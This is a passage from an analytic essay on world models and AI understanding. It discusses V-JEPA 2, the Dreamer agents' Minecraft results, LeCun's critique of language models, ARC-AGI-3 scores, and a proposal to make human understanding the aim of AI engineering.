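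which is the sum of the differences between the numbers in the predicted representation and those in the goal's. If the goal were (4, 2, 1), a plan predicted to give (3, 2, 1) would score 1 and one predicted to give (4, 0, 2) would score 3, so the first is better. Real representations have about 360,000 numbers. The robot tries variations on the best plans, carries out the first movement of the winner, takes another picture and plans again.

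The robots were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the arm came within 4 centimetres of the target each time. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere, though it needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so small differences between systems mean little. The comparison systems also had different training data, which makes it hard to credit any advantage to the world model alone.

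### What happens without the model

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. In all eight groups of tasks, it beat PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a world model. On one group, games with randomly generated levels, it only matched a specialised algorithm that also has no world model.

DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or training on a series of easier tasks. A player has to collect wood, stone and iron and make a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. An OpenAI system called VPT had already found diamonds without a world model by copying people and then practising in the game. Its training took nine days on 720 graphics processors, compared with nine days on one for DreamerV3. But VPT had to make its tools with a mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3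 had simpler crafting commands. The comparison suggests that an agent doesn't need a world model to find diamonds, but that having one can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn how.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, allows a closer comparison. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the real game. They also trained versions that lacked some of its parts, and tested each in 1,000 hour-long games.

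| Agent | Made a stone pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies human play, starting from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Copies human play, starting from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Copies human play, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, which also practises inside the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

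The bottom two agents share a world model, but only one practised inside it. Practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points, far more than chance could plausibly explain over 1,000 games, and cut the average time from 17 minutes to 13. It made no real difference for the stone pickaxe, which the agent could already make by copying people. Thórisson and colleagues did not run a test like this on AERA, and Firt's design can't be tested this way yet because it hasn't been built.

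The jump from 0.6% to 16.9% is larger but harder to interpret, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the agent that started from scratch learned only from stretches in which a player completed a relevant task. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data.

A person also helped with the planning. During the test, Dreamer 4 follows a list of 25 instructions, beginning with collecting logs and making planks. In a version without instructions, the agent built on the world model to copy people made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games. A model of how Minecraft works evidently did little to help an agent that wasn't told what to do next.

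Hafner and colleagues tested the world model by having a person play inside it, as if it were the game. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built, the player could complete only 5. These tasks test what-if predictions, because the model has to show what would happen if the player did something else. An agent can apparently benefit from such a model even though its memory covers only 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

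Hafner and colleagues made a series of design changes that improved their model's score on a standard measure of video quality from 306 to 57, where lower is better. They also measured the video's speed, but not whether agents trained in the worse versions played worse, which would be useful to know.

On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either reconstructing images or predicting rewards from shaping DreamerV3's codes. Performance depended mostly on reconstructing images, which isn't specific to any task. This is fairly good evidence that learning about the world in general can help an agent more than learning only what earns reward. It's also awkward for the argument about blades of grass, because V-JEPA 2 was designed to avoid reconstructing images. The two systems do different tasks, so the results don't show which method is better.

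### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who helped create V-JEPA 2, thinks companies are relying on the wrong kind of system. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

A large language model learns from more text than a person could read in 100,000 years. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in at least as much data through her eyes. Most of what she knows about objects and people comes from watching and touching them, and little of it is written down.

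Another concerns errors. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer is 37% for 100 pieces but 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun also argues that an intelligent system should predict the consequences of possible actions and use those predictions to choose an action, as V-JEPA 2 does, rather than just continue a text.

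The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrected nine mistakes in ten, the effective error rate would be 0.1%, and an answer of 1,000 pieces would be right 37% of the time. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If that model is still essentially a language model, errors don't build up as the argument requires. LeCun could reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to text, and that an outside checker can show the model where it went wrong. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

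The argument from data is harder to assess. People who have been blind from birth reach human-level intelligence with no visual data, though they still learn a great deal by touch and hearing. Many language models now learn from images too. If an agent can achieve enough different goals, the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that it has learned the information in a world model, whatever it was trained on. LeCun would have to show that language models can't become that capable. The theorem doesn't settle whether they can, because it only covers agents that already are.

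In Minecraft, the agent that started from Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe far more often than the one that started from scratch, so training on text and images helped it act in a world it could see. The agent that started from the world model did better still, although Gemma 3's training had used much more data and computing power. This supports LeCun's view that predicting video is an efficient way to learn physical tasks, but not the stronger claim that language models can't learn them.

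### The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score also depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while the best score by a leading AI model at the test's release in March was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

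The September figure comes from what ARC Prize calls its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's test with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the growing record of what the model has seen and done. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

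Anyone who said in March that such a score would require a system with an explicitly built world model should be less confident now. Nobody announced that they had designed Astra around an account of understanding. On an ability-based account, the score is a sign of growing understanding, because learning the rules of an unfamiliar game and using them is close to what philosophers such as Woodward mean by understanding.

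But Astra differs from the March models in many ways, and the scores don't show how much of the rise came from its size, its data or any practice on similar games. To find out whether having a model of each game matters, researchers would have to do something like the Minecraft comparison. For instance, if a system wrote down the rules as it discovered them, researchers could change a rule in its notes and see whether its play changed to match.

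The two harnesses do provide a controlled comparison, since both used the same model. Managing the model's records better raised the score by 37 points. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the trained system scored 62.7% with ordinary support, while an embedded system with better support solved nearly everything, so a buyer needs to know which of the two she is getting.

An idea about intelligence did influence these systems indirectly. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he designed the tests accordingly, which gave companies a score to improve. A concept can guide engineers by shaping the test they are trying to pass, even if they never use it to choose an architecture. But like any test, it is subject to Goodhart's law and can become a less reliable measure once engineers optimize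 for it.

### Which design questions matter to an engineer

Chen and colleagues list sample questions for each stage of AI development, but they don't expect every developer to ask all of them. An engineer has a practical reason to ask one of these questions if she can find the answer and it would affect what she does. As the table shows, several of the questions meet both conditions, and some of the examples come from the Minecraft work.

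| Question | A decision it might affect | Would it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data have a faithful causal link to the target? | Whether to use recorded key presses or a program's guesses about them | Yes |
| Which range of abilities are we aiming for? | Where to collect data | Yes |
| Which architectures and objectives encourage deeper models? | Whether the model should redraw images | Not until she has tried both |
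| Has the system learned the intended representations? | What to change in the next round of training | Yes, if she can find them |
| Do scores reflect competence in the real world? | Which system to deploy | Yes |
| Could the system have experiences? | Whether to build it | Possibly, but she can't find out |

Asking about causal links can save a lot of work. VPT learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, for which another program had guessed the players' key presses. Without practice in the game, it never made a wooden pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues trained a comparable agent on real key presses, using part of a collection about a hundredth of the size, and it made one in 34% of games. They also used newer methods and selected the most relevant recordings, so the quality of the causal link is not the only possible explanation.

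Deciding on the range of abilities can show an engineer which data she can do without. Minecraft has an ordinary world and two strange ones, one full of lava and the other of black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three, but gave it recorded actions only from the ordinary one. On two measures of how accurately it predicted the effects of actions in the strange worlds, the model scored 76% and 80%, where 0% is the score of a model given no recorded actions and 100% that of a model given all of them. In an earlier experiment, a model given no video of the lava world predicted it poorly. So an engineer who wanted an agent to work in the lava world would need video of it, but could largely do without recordings of players' actions there.

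The question about deeper models is the closest to a theory of understanding and the least helpful. The makers of both DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2 could accept its aim, although they made opposite choices about whether to reconstruct images. An engineer would learn more by training versions with and without reconstruction on her own task. Similarly, if she were deciding whether to combine pictures and text early or late in a network to preserve its connection to the target, she could compare the results of each, and it's unclear what the idea of a connection would add.

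Looking for the intended representations helps most when researchers can't tell from the score why a system failed, as with the taxi network's wrong turns.

### Making human understanding the aim

All of these designs aim at a machine that understands, or at least performs as if it did. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose that engineers should aim instead at understanding in the people who use the machine. They treat whether the AI itself understands as a separate question. They start from the prospect that AI will produce and check results more reliably than people can, as OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts suggest it might. People would then no longer need to understand the results to catch mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues give four kinds of reason, or *rationales*, for wanting to understand them anyway.

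- **Reflective agency.** Understanding the alternatives helps people decide what they want. Someone who explores different careers may change her goals.
- **Effective action.** It helps them achieve a goal they already have, as when an engineer has to know why a program fails before she can repair it.
- **Collective governance.** Members of a community need to know who would benefit from a public investment, who would bear the risks and who is accountable.
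- **Epistemic value.** Some people want to understand a proof just because they are curious.

Their architecture has one component that produces results, one that verifies them, one that supports their use, and one for learning and exploration. All four exchange information through shared records, which include failed attempts, evidence and known limitations as well as results. People can take part in any of the work, or repeat it separately for practice. The records track separately whether a result has passed its checks, whether a person understands it, and whether anyone has approved a change of goal, so passing a quiz doesn't authorise anything.

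Zhu and colleagues add five reusable design patterns. In one, an engineer can reconstruct a fault and test possible repairs in a separate workspace after the AI's repair is in use. In another, a team takes over responsibility for a system only after showing that it can apply what it has been told.

One of their two hypothetical cases shows how this could change a project. An AI has found an energy-storage material that works well enough in tests within certain limits. Two explanations of why the material degrades fit all the measurements. A team that cared only about performance could stop testing. A team that wanted its scientists to understand the degradation might pay for another trial, under conditions where the explanations predict different results, even though the decision to use the material would stay the same.

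The proposal by Zhu and colleagues is more definite than telling an engineer to make a machine understand. They ask her to specify who should understand what, why, how well and with what help, what may be sacrificed for that understanding, and how anyone will check it. But the proposal can't show that aiming at understanding improves the machine's performance. It isn't meant to, since its main point is that human understanding is worth some sacrifice even when performance stays the same.

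It is also unknown whether the designs would help people understand more. Zhu and colleagues write that their cases "do not measure human understanding or demonstrate effectiveness", and acknowledge that they judged their own proposal. In both cases, they conclude that a simpler assistant might do as well if someone were clearly responsible for following up on questions and correcting misleading explanations.

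Zhu and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that design makes a difference. In one, high-school students who had unrestricted help from an AI did worse when they later worked without it. In another, students learned more from a carefully structured AI tutor than in a class. These studies compare ways of teaching, so they only indirectly support an architecture meant for laboratories and public bodies. They call for trials that compare different implementations on matched tasks, measuring how well people reason about unfamiliar cases and what resources the extra coordination requires.
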